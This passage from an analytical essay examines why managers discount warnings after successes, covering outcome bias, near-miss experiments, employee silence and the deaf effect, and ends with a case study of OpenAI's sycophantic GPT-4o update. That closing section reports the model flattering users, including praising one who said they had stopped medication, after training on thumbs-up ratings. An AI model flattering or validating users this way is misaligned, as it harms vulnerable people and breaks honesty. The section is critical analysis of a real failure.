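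But Sedlar and colleagues count 21 of the 33 studies as relying on secondary data, and describe seven of the others as case studies. Many of the cases are accidents, so combining them does not remove the selection problem. The reviewers did not formally assess the studies' quality, only one reviewer coded the texts, and they describe the model they built from the results as untested.

The review also suggests that researchers use "normalisation of deviance" for different explanations. Growing comfort with risk appears in eight of the nine studies of energy and process industries but only three of the 14 on healthcare, while production pressure appears in 11 of those 14. These figures reflect what researchers chose to discuss, so they don't show that pressure matters more than growing comfort with risk in hospitals. But they do show that a study can report normalisation of deviance without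 offering evidence that past success made people less worried.

### The missing count of warnings

None of this research measures the share of frontline warnings that are right. Madsen and Desai counted launches, so their data don't show how many warnings, if any, came before a failed launch. The airline researchers counted accidents and near misses, and Sedlar and colleagues counted publications. NASA's anomaly reports are a little closer to a record of warnings, but they record faults in flight rather than people's objections.

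Measuring that share would require a list of every warning in some period, whatever happened next. Each entry would need a date, the name of the part and a description of what its author expected to go wrong, all written before anyone knew the outcome. Researchers would then have to find out whether each hazard was real, preferably by inspection. Waiting for accidents would miss some real hazards, because a hazard can stay harmless for years, and managers who act on a warning may prevent the accident that would have confirmed it. The inspection that found the crack in Titan's first hull confirmed other people's warnings without anyone being hurt. Ideally, inspectors would not know how managers had responded or what had happened since, so that hindsight could not affect their judgment.

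Inspectors could estimate what share of the disregarded warnings were right without checking every one. In the invented example, managers set aside 500 warnings, of which 50 were right. If inspectors checked 100 of them at random and found ten real hazards, they could estimate the share at 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 5 to 18 per cent. Inquiries into the five accidents could not produce that estimate.

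To show whether reassuring results mislead managers, the list would also have to include the latest test result and the manager's reason for each decision. Researchers could then compare how managers treated similar warnings before and after a pass, and how often the warnings in each group were right. If warnings were right much less often after a pass, managers would have good reason to give them less weight, though how much less would depend on how harmful an accident would be. If warnings were right just as often, the pass would have misled any manager who discounted them.

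Keeping the list might discourage engineers from raising warnings they are unsure about, because they would know that someone would later mark each one right or wrong. The recorded share of correct warnings would then rise, even though managers were hearing about fewer hazards.

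## Experiments on how success changes judgments of risk

Experiments can give two groups the same hazard and deadline and vary only what each group knows about earlier successes, so production pressure can't explain any difference in their behavior. Most of these experiments have found that people take more risk after a lucky escape, but few include a colleague who objects.

### Judging decisions by their results

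The heart operation described earlier was one of 15 cases in the first of Baron and Hershey's five experiments. They asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to affect the ratings. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had still favoured decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but outcomes had shifted their ratings by between 0.29 and 1.43 points on the scale from −3 to 3.

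Students might have suspected that the physicians knew something they didn't, so Baron and Hershey also tried bets that depended on a fair roulette wheel. Forty students rated other people's choices from −30 to 30. When a man gave up a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300, they rated his choice 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

These comparisons don't show whether success makes a decision look better or failure makes it look worse, and only the first effect would count as reassurance. Baron and Hershey's last experiment helps separate the two because it measured students' willingness to trust a classmate before and after they learned the outcomes of the classmate's choices. They asked 111 students how willing they would be to let a classmate choose gambles for both of them, then asked again after describing two of the classmate's choices. In one version, the classmate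 drew from a deck with an unknown mix of cards and then switched to an ordinary deck. After two wins, 13 students became more willing to trust the classmate and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 less. But the classmate who won had chosen worse than the one who lost, because drawing a winning card from the unknown deck is a reason to stay with it.

Another of their experiments contains a result about tests that they mention only in a footnote. A woman has a 5 per cent chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it at once only if the chance is at least 20 per cent. An X-ray would detect 80 per cent of cancers but also give a false alarm for 20 per cent of healthy women. Even a positive result would raise the chance to only about 17 per cent, so the X-ray has costs and risks but cannot justify treatment. Forty-one students rated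 the physician's decision from −30 to 30:

| | Patient turned out to have cancer | Patient turned out to be healthy |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray done, result negative, no treatment | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| No X-ray, no treatment | −9.3 | −1.0 |

The pointless X-ray improved the physician's rating by about 18 to 20 points, while good luck improved it by 6 to 8. Another 29 students gave similar ratings in a later experiment. Most of them probably didn't do the arithmetic, and a negative X-ray does make cancer less likely. But a favourable test result seems to make a decision look careful even when the test could not have changed what the physician should have done.

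Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people from an online labour market, and registered their plans in advance. Each person read only one version, so nobody could copy their own earlier answer. When the physician had made the decision, the average rating was 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. When the patient had made the decision, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. FORRT's database lists this as the only replication of Baron and Hershey.

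The replication makes it less clear that people are violating their own principles. Only 44 participants thought outcomes should not count, and they still showed the bias, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Most of the others apparently thought it was correct to judge by results. Reminding people that outcomes should not count is unlikely to help much if they disagree.

Aiyer and colleagues tested only one medical story, but they cite evidence from other settings. Basketball coaches, for example, were more likely to change strategy after a loss, even one so narrow that it gave them almost no information. They also cite work suggesting that senior medical staff show less outcome bias.

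### Near misses that people count as successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission ended in success, a near miss or failure. They and Peter Madsen described the scenario in a 2011 Harvard Business Review article. The manager, who was responsible for an unmanned spacecraft and short of time, had skipped a peer review and an investigation of a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused trouble after launch, but the spacecraft could still send data because the sun happened to be in a helpful position. In the failure version, the sun was in the wrong position and the mission was lost. People rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but differently after the failure.

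The manager made the same decisions in all three versions, so a judge who ignored luck would have given the same rating every time. Rating the success and the near miss equally is therefore not an error in itself. However, the near miss proved that the design flaw was real, which the success did not. Participants seem to have put little blame on the manager for not investigating a real flaw. An organisation that judges its managers this way gives them little reason to find out what nearly went wrong.

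*Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) describes an experiment by Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey with 142 pilots. The participants read about people who took off in doubtful weather without being qualified to fly on instruments. Some of these flights were uneventful, some ran into poor visibility and turned back safely, and some crashed. The participants judged the close calls much like the uneventful flights, but thought that those who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, but PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* describes outcome bias in another experiment, with 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments.

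### Knowing the odds and taking the risk anyway

Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether knowing about near misses changes what people do next. In the version the Harvard Business Review article describes, participants operated a simulated rover on Mars and decided each day whether to drive it. On the second day they learned of a 95 per cent chance of a severe sandstorm, which would have a 40 per cent chance of wrecking the wheels. Half also learned that the rover had driven through sandstorms before without damage. About 75 per cent of this group drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

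In one experiment in the supplement to Dillon and Tinsley, both groups read the same failure data, and the only difference in their instructions was one extra paragraph for the near-miss group.

In the rover task, both groups said the risk of wheel failure was 40 per cent. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing calculated risk (a statistical probability) from felt risk (how dangerous a situation seems). They suggest that people work out the probability by following rules, while the feeling comes from association. A participant who associates sandstorms with safe arrivals may write down 40 per cent and still feel fairly comfortable. If this is right, giving managers a more accurate risk estimate will not necessarily make them more careful.

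Participants may instead have been reasoning sensibly. Suppose the 40 per cent figure came from ten earlier storms, four of which wrecked the wheels. If the rover then survived three more, the best simple estimate would fall to 4 in 13, or about 31 per cent. Some people who would not drive at 40 per cent might reasonably do so at 31. Dillon and Tinsley considered this kind of updating and concluded that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of damage.

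That is decent evidence against the rival explanation, but it relies on people reporting their real beliefs. Someone who has just read the number 40 will probably write 40 when asked for the risk, even if three safe storms have made them doubt it. Asking people to bet on whether the wheels would survive might have been a better measure of what they believed.

### "It held" and "it almost failed"

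*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), by the same researchers, found that people who knew of earlier near misses were less likely to buy flood insurance, both among the general public and among people with a special interest in risk and natural disasters. Some of them chose no insurance at all, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. A second study, on whether to evacuate, also varied the stated probability of damage, and the near-miss information still had a strong effect.

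In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise. Dillon calls the reassuring near misses "resilient" and the alarming ones "vulnerable" in *Close encounters*.

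A family whose house survives a hurricane undamaged may conclude that the house is strong. If the storm also dropped a tree on their empty car, they may think about who could have been sitting in it. The tree is also evidence that the storm was strong enough to bring down trees. Dillon acknowledges that a vulnerable near miss like this one adds information about harm, so some of the extra caution that follows it could be a sensible response to worse news. To isolate the effect of framing, an experimenter would have to describe the same damage in both versions, once as a defence that held and once as one that nearly failed.

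People also differ in which interpretation they tend to make. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online participants, that measures this tendency. Participants' answers helped predict how they would respond to a near miss in a disaster scenario.

It is less clear why resilient near misses make people take more risk. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) repeated the hurricane result and tested warning messages that might offset the effect. They found that participants' general optimism helped explain the result, while their appetite for risk did not change. Dillon has elsewhere suggested that people change their view of how bad the consequences would be, rather than how likely they are. In *Construal level theory and risky decision making following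 near‐miss events*, Kirshner (2021) attributes the effect to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often something generally happens. These explanations can overlap, but they suggest different remedies. Correcting people's sense of the odds would not help if their sense of the consequences had changed.

Dillon and Tinsley's group ran most of these studies, so their repeated positive results are weaker support than an independent replication would be. The study of 142 pilots is independent, but it tested how people judge a near miss, not whether they then take more risk.

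Results from imagined hurricanes may also not carry over to real ones. Reinhardt, in *Imagining Worse than Reality*, compared the two and found that people reacted more strongly to hypothetical disasters. Dillon cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's field study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether people left. The study tests the effect of false alarms more than of lucky escapes, but it is a reason to doubt that one harmless storm always makes people careless.

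Tinsley and colleagues study only "chance-dependent good outcomes" and exclude last-minute rescues, which also limits what their results can explain. Many of the shuttle's safe flights resulted from both luck and working defences, such as a backup ring that held. The experiments are most relevant to the part of a success that was due to luck, and managers often don't know how large that part was.

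### Why small samples hide rare events

Participants in the near-miss studies mostly read about past events, but managers often learn about a system by watching it work. Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared learning from descriptions with learning from experience in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004).

In one experiment, 100 students made a series of choices between gambles. In one choice, they could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, an average loss of 3.2 points. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one result each time, before making a choice that counted. Of the students who read the odds, 36 per cent took the gamble, compared with 72 per cent of those who used the buttons.

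Students typically pressed the buttons about 15 times in all, or roughly seven times each. The chance of pressing the gamble's button seven times without seeing the loss is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

If 100 students each pressed it seven times, about 48 would see no losses, 37 would see one and 15 would see two or more. A student who saw one loss would estimate that each press loses 32/7, or about 4.6 points, on average, and would have good reason to avoid the gamble. The students' estimates would be right on average, but the largest group, the 48 who saw no losses, would think there was no danger.

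Rarer and more serious events are even easier to miss. For example, the space shuttle flew safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster, and that record was likely even if the risk was 1 in 100 per flight.

Small samples don't fully explain the students' choices. If everyone had relied only on seven draws, about 48 per cent would have taken the gamble, but 72 per cent did, although only 25 students in each group faced this choice. Hertwig and colleagues found that recent draws had more influence than earlier ones, which would help people forget a loss they had seen. In 2018, Dirk Wulff, Max Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled later experiments with more than 6,000 participants and over 70,000 choices, and again found a gap between description and experience. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when there was almost no sampling error.

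An engineer's warning usually describes something rare, while a run of safe flights gives a manager direct experience. The button experiments suggest that people who know a risk only from experience will worry less than people who have read the odds. They don't show how people react when they have both the experience and a description of the risk, as managers who receive a warning usually do.

### The missing colleague

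The rover task came closest to testing whether people disregard warnings after a success, because every participant had the failure statistics and half also knew about past successes. But the 40 per cent failure rate shown on the screen was undisputed. An engineer's warning may be vague or mistaken, so a manager has to decide how much to trust the engineer, who may also repeat the warning.

Even a large effect of success on risk-taking would not prove that success makes people discount warnings. Suppose that an experiment measured how many people went ahead with a risky launch, and produced one of two results after good news:

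| | Nobody warns | A colleague warns |
|---|---|---|
| No reassuring result | 50% go ahead | 30% go ahead |
| Reassuring result, first possibility | 80% go ahead | 60% go ahead |
| Reassuring result, second possibility | 80% go ahead | 78% go ahead |

In both possibilities, the good news makes people take more risk. In the first, the warning still stops 20 people in every 100, as it did without the good news. In the second, the warning loses most of its effect, which the fourth element of the pattern requires. Dillon and Tinsley varied the good news but not the warning, so their results can't distinguish between the two. Experiments on the deaf effect, a decision-maker's failure to act on bad news that someone has delivered, do include a messenger.

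The tasks were also short, and the participants mostly decided alone. A manager at NASA had grown used to years of safe flights, worked with colleagues who had too, and had a reputation that depended on earlier decisions to fly. Any of these could make the effect of success stronger than it was in the experiments. But managers also have more time to think than someone reading a paragraph on a screen, and much more to lose, which could make the effect weaker.

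Dillon thinks groups are the natural next subject, and asks which view a group would adopt if some members had experienced a resilient near miss and others a vulnerable one. The shuttle's engineers and managers were often in roughly this position. After the flight of April 1985, engineers examined a ring badly burned by gas, while most people at NASA had seen only a safe landing. An experimenter could recreate this by showing the damage to one member of a team, telling the others only that the mission succeeded, and letting the team decide whether to fly again.

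## Why warnings are not voiced or not heard

In the near-miss experiments, nobody objected to the risky choice. Outside the laboratory, a warning comes from a person and can fail at three points. The person who sees the hazard may say nothing, managers may soften the message as they pass it up, or the decision-maker may hear it and go ahead anyway. All three happened at NASA. Rodney Rocha wrote an angry email but never sent it, 26 charts on seal damage were cut to two on the way to headquarters, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers.

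Managers may fail to act on a concern because staff kept quiet or softened the warning, rather than because good results made the managers stop listening. Silence and softened warnings can also falsely reassure managers, who may take a lack of complaints to mean that there are no problems.

### Warnings that nobody gives

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) gave that name to employees' widespread withholding of information about possible problems. In a shorter version, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to top managers' fear of negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and to the unspoken beliefs many of them hold that employees are self-interested, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for criticism and react badly when they get it. Employees compare notes and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or useless.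 The managers may then take the silence as a sign of consensus and success.

The evidence for this theory is thinner than its popularity suggests. Morrison and Milliken cite a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought that their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. For a later study, *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees from various industries, according to Institute for PR's *Employee Silence and Upward Communication*. About 85 per cent had at some point felt unable to raise a concern. The belief that speaking up would make no difference was the third most common reason for keeping quiet, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*.

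Interviews like these are good evidence that employees keep quiet and of why they think they do. They can't show how often this happens, because someone who spoke up fifty times and held back once would still count towards the 85 per cent. They also can't show that the concerns were right, or that managers would have ignored them. Employees may be wrong about the danger of speaking up. Morrison and Milliken describe how a dissenter might miss a promotion for an unrelated reason, and colleagues then spread the story that dissent was the cause. Employees also rarely know what reassured their managers, so interviewing them won't reveal whether managers stopped listening because a test was passed.

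The Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson studied when people speak up. She defined psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking for help. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety reported more of this behaviour. The data came mostly from one company at one time, so they don't show whether safety makes people speak up or whether people feel safe because speaking up has gone well in their team.

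Edmondson's earlier study of drug errors, published in 1996, is more relevant to reassuring results. She compared eight hospital units and found more recorded errors on the better-led ones, where she had expected fewer. She concluded that nurses on those units were more willing to report and discuss errors. A second researcher, who had not seen the error figures, also found large differences in how openly staff talked about mistakes. Eight units is a very small sample, and the better-led ones could conceivably have made more errors. But if Edmondson was right, a manager who ranked the units by recorded errors would have been most reassured about the units where nurses were most afraid to talk.

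### Warnings that soften on the way up

People are reluctant to pass on bad news even when it isn't their fault. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the "mum effect" in 1970. They had students take a telephone message asking another participant to call home about either good or bad news. The students were more likely to mention which kind it was when the news was good. The recipient was a stranger with no power over them, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation.

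In companies, senior managers often take weeks or months, and sometimes years, to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong, according to *Why didn't somebody tell me?* by Keil, Smith and colleagues. *Reporting bad news on software projects*, by Keil, Im and Mähring, describes a role-playing experiment in the United States and South Korea that gave some participants an opportunity to shift the blame for a software project's problems, making the bad news less embarrassing to report. Americans who had this opportunity were more willing to report the problems, but the difference among the Koreans was not statistically significant. The American result suggests that the wish to save face, as well as fear of the boss, discourages people from reporting bad news.

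Small losses at each level add up. If a report passes through four managers, and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping an engineer's caveat in the summary, the caveat reaches the top only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴), even if no manager is especially careless. This is part of what Vaughan meant by structural secrecy. A favourable test result probably makes managers more likely to drop the caveat, because it gives them good news to report instead, but these experiments did not test that.

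### Warnings that arrive and change nothing

Mark Keil and Daniel Robey coined the term "deaf effect" after auditors of software projects told them about organisations that had not acted on reports of serious problems. Researchers have since tried to reproduce the effect in the laboratory, where they can keep the bad news the same and change who delivers it.

*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) describes an experiment with 105 undergraduates. Each played the leader of a software project who had just received a report of serious problems. Management was pressing for a launch, and the student had to choose between launching the system and delaying it for more testing. The researchers varied how credible the reporter was and whether reporting such problems was part of the reporter's job. They also measured how risky each student thought the project was and how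 willing they were to take risks.

Both features of the reporter mattered, apparently because they affected how relevant the report seemed. Students who judged the report relevant were more willing to change course, and they found it more relevant if it came from a credible person or from someone whose job was to make such reports. *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (Cuellar, Keil and Johnson, 2006) had already linked credibility to relevance in an experiment with an auditor as the messenger. The reporter's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed. *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation* (Lee, Cuellar and colleagues, 2014) reached similar conclusions about credibility and role, and found that men were more likely than women to disregard the report. The same small group of researchers worked on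 all of these studies, so they aren't independent replications.

Credibility may not be enough to get a warning heard. Internal auditors are credible and warning managers is part of their job, yet managers still ignore them. Arno Nuijten studied this problem in his dissertation, *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*. *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports experiments on software projects that varied the relationship between the auditor and the manager. For some participants, the auditor seemed to be a partner who was there to help the manager succeed; for others, the auditor seemed to be an opponent who was there to expose the manager's failures. Participants were less likely to disregard the warning when it came from a partner.

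| Factor | Varied or measured | People were more inclined to carry on if |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Varied | the messenger did not seem credible |
| Role | Varied | reporting problems was not the messenger's job |
| Relationship | Varied | the messenger seemed to be an opponent |
| Perceived risk | Measured | they already thought the risk was low |

Some of this is sensible, since a warning from a credible person is better evidence. Ignoring an auditor for being an opponent is harder to defend, though an opponent might have more reason to exaggerate. The experiments show what influences people's decisions, but not that those who launched the software made a mistake.

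The last row of the table is the most relevant to reassuring results. In his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) concluded that people tend to dismiss bad news as irrelevant when they see little risk of failure and don't find the reporter credible. Dillon and Tinsley had found that harmless near misses make people feel safer. Together, these results suggest that a good test can lower a manager's sense of risk, so that the manager dismisses an engineer's warning as irrelevant.

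This causal path is plausible, but none of these studies tested it from start to finish. Cuellar measured perceived risk without varying it, so the influence could run the other way, and students may have judged the project safe because they had already dismissed the report. None of the deaf-effect experiments varied the good news either, though they could easily have done so by telling half of the project leaders that their system had just passed a test.

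### Power and the weight of advice

Managers may also discount a warning because they are in charge. See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, asked 254 adults to estimate the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power, others about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers calculated how far each participant moved:

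weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People who had recalled having power gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.28 for people who had recalled lacking power and 0.26 for the control group. Someone who guessed $20 and was advised $30 would therefore end up at about $21.90 after recalling power and $22.80 after recalling a lack of it.

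The advice was correct to the nearest dollar, though participants didn't know that. Even the control group, who had no rank to protect and no successful test to reassure them, moved only about a quarter of the way towards the right answer. This makes it harder to show that a reassuring test result caused a manager to disregard a warning, because the manager might have given the warning nearly as little weight before the test.

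Participants who had recalled power were also more confident in their first estimates, although these were no more accurate, and their confidence seemed to partly explain why they took less advice. A run of successes might also raise managers' confidence and so lead them to discount advice, but See and colleagues did not test this. They did find that, among 208 people about to start business school, those who rated themselves as more powerful at work took slightly less advice, according to their co-workers.

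The evidence that ignoring advice made the powerful less accurate is weaker. In a further experiment, 126 students estimated university tuition fees and received advice of varying quality. Final estimates were off by an average of $10,015 among students who had recalled having power and $8,748 among those who had recalled lacking it. The paper's abstract reports this as a finding, but if power made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 9 per cent of the time, which is above the usual threshold of 5 per cent.

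Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking*, found a gap more than five times as wide as See and colleagues did. They used a similar writing exercise and another set of coin jars, and the average weight on advice was 0.14 after participants recalled having power and 0.63 after they recalled being powerless. In another of their experiments, some participants learned that their adviser had been among the top 5 per cent of earlier performers. Those who had recalled having power ignored this expert completely in 56 per cent of their judgments, compared with 7 per cent for those who had recalled being powerless. The researchers thought that experts made powerful people feel competitive.

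These figures, if sound, would help explain how a chief executive could disregard a room full of specialists. But a Harvard investigation concluded that Francesca Gino, who co-wrote the paper, had intentionally committed research misconduct in other work, and the university revoked her tenure, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Unprecedented punishment for Harvard behavioral scientist accused of falsifying data* (2025). Gino denies the allegations. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit, according to Chavez's *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* (2026). She has asked him to reconsider his ruling on one of the claims, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán's *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (2026).

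Many Co-Authors, a project that asked Gino's collaborators where their data came from, lists her as involved in collecting the data for all four experiments in the 2012 paper. The project does not check the answers it receives. Her reported involvement is a good reason to rely on the smaller effect unless independent researchers reproduce the larger one, though it does not show that anything is wrong with these data.

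Even the smaller effect comes from having people write about a memory, which is a weak substitute for running a company. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that some researchers have questioned whether such exercises have reliable effects, and argue that the effects depend on how easily people can recall an episode of power.

### Managers who seek comfort and managers who seek problems

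Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2014) used interviews, surveys, observation and board minutes to study managers in English hospitals. Their paper, *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service*, contrasts two ways in which senior staff used information. Those engaged in "problem-sensing" looked for weaknesses, drew on many sources, and valued informal ones such as unannounced ward visits and conversations with staff. Those engaged in "comfort-seeking" wanted reassurance that all was well, collected a narrow range of data, and concentrated on showing outside bodies that the hospital met their requirements. They were liable to treat staff who raised concerns as whiners or troublemakers.

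Managers who disregard warnings after a successful test may have become complacent because of the result, or they may be comfort-seeking. A complacent manager would have paid more attention without the reassuring result. A comfort-seeking manager wants reassurance before any result arrives and, if one test came back badly, might look for a better number elsewhere. This resembles Reason's account of managers who avoid bad news by listing the safety devices they already have. A record of managers who listened until a success and then stopped would support complacency, while a record of managers who never listened and cited a new reason each time would support comfort-seeking. Stockton Rush's rejection of Lochridge's report in early 2018 looks more like comfort-seeking, because Titan had not yet made any deep dives.

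The same person can do both. The Texas City refinery's manager commissioned the survey that uncovered his workers' fears, one of the clearest cases of problem-sensing in the accident reports, yet he passed on its results alongside good news about safety performance. So it is probably better to use the terms for what managers do on a given occasion than for types of manager.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues based the contrast mainly on what people told them and what they observed. It is a useful description, but it doesn't establish how common comfort-seeking is, or that patients come to more harm where managers do it. Researchers who know that a hospital has a poor reputation may also be quicker to see its managers as seeking comfort. And a manager who has good grounds for confidence may sound much like one who doesn't in an interview.

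### When the same person warns again

Repeating a warning may make the person giving it less credible. A manager may start to attribute the warning to the warner's character. Morrison and Milliken note that people who receive negative feedback often attack the credibility of its source, and that managers may assume that employees who object to a change feel personally threatened by it. Repeating the warning may also damage their relationship. Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Partners or opponents*, interviewed heads of internal audit about cases in which managers had ignored a warning, and found that what the auditors did next affected their relationship with the managers. An auditor who goes over a manager's head may come to look like an opponent, and the experiments suggest that managers listen less to opponents.

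The third way comes directly from reassuring results, because each safe flight can make an engineer's last warning look like a false alarm. How much credibility the engineer should lose depends on how often the warning said the fault would cause a failure. Suppose a manager initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the engineer has found a real fault, and knows that the flights are safe if there is no fault. If the engineer said that the fault would destroy one flight in ten, then after 24 safe flights the manager should think there is only about a 7 per cent chance that the engineer is right. If the engineer said one flight in a hundred, the chance should fall only to 44 per cent. If the engineer said only that the part "could fail", the manager can read the warning as predicting frequent failures and conclude that 24 safe flights have disproved it.

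The idea that messengers lose credibility by repeating a warning is an inference from these separate findings. The deaf-effect experiments varied who the messenger was but not how often the messenger had spoken before. Research on false alarms is relevant but doesn't settle the question. One needless hurricane evacuation did little to discourage people in South Carolina from evacuating the next time, but a manager may respond differently to a colleague they have begun to find tiresome than the public does to a weather service.

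Records from real organisations can't easily settle whether repetition weakens a warning, either. Managers who act on a first warning never receive a fifth, so most people who have warned five times have managers who weren't listening to begin with. Their warnings would appear to lose force with repetition even if repetition didn't damage their credibility. The Titan record contains a small example in the other direction, since Rush dismissed the warnings of 2018 but scheduled more tests after those of 2019. The later warnings came from different people and included new evidence, so they didn't just repeat the earlier ones.

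## Two documented cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has published accounts of two episodes in which staff noticed a problem with a model before the public did. In April 2025, it released an update to ChatGPT that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked another company. Both accounts describe OpenAI's own decisions, so reporters' later interviews with its employees are a useful check.

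### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in early 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. The model writes responses, several "reward signals" score them for qualities such as accuracy and safety, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For the April update, engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early view was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, or trying to please users at the expense of helping them.

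Engineers made many versions of the update and kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI then tried these versions on some of its users in A/B tests, which compare how people respond to different versions of a product. A version that staff called HH did best. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the article, and four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

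Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH before the launch and thought it felt off. Accounts differ on how clearly the team explained why. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour "slightly off", but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate users with over-the-top language, and that the team set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy.

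Both accounts could be true if people discussed sycophancy on Slack but never raised it in the formal review. The employees spoke after the company had learned what was wrong with HH, so dated messages from the channel would be better evidence than their memories.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Other replies that users reported were more worrying. In one exchange listed in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

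By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started moving everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it wrote that launching the update had been "the wrong call".

The replies show that the hazard was real, but it's harder to connect HH to lasting injuries. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but HH was available for only about four days. The late-March version that replaced it was also somewhat sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to return to an even earlier version because it would have lost the March version's gains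 in maths, science and coding.

### Why the numbers prevailed

OpenAI wrote that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users who had tried it. This is unusually direct evidence for the fourth element, because OpenAI itself named the result that outweighed its testers' doubts. BP's vice-president gave a similar reason for not intervening at Texas City, and OpenAI's explanation may be self-serving in the same way.

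The user tests were poor evidence about sycophancy. Engineers had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up, and the A/B tests then measured thumbs-up, users' preferences and how much they used the model. A flattering model should do well on all three. As an invented example, suppose that 20 per cent of updates are too sycophantic, and that these win their A/B tests 80 per cent of the time while other updates win 50 per cent of the time. An update that wins then has about a 29 per cent chance of being too sycophantic, up from 20 per cent before the test. If the real figures were similar, the good result should have made managers slightly more worried about flattery.

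The model generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on prepared sets of questions, but none of the offline evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI was already working on a test for sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Until OpenAI finished its own, the expert testers were the part of the review most likely to notice the problem. Managers could have realised this before the launch by asking which of their results would have looked worse if the model had been too flattering.

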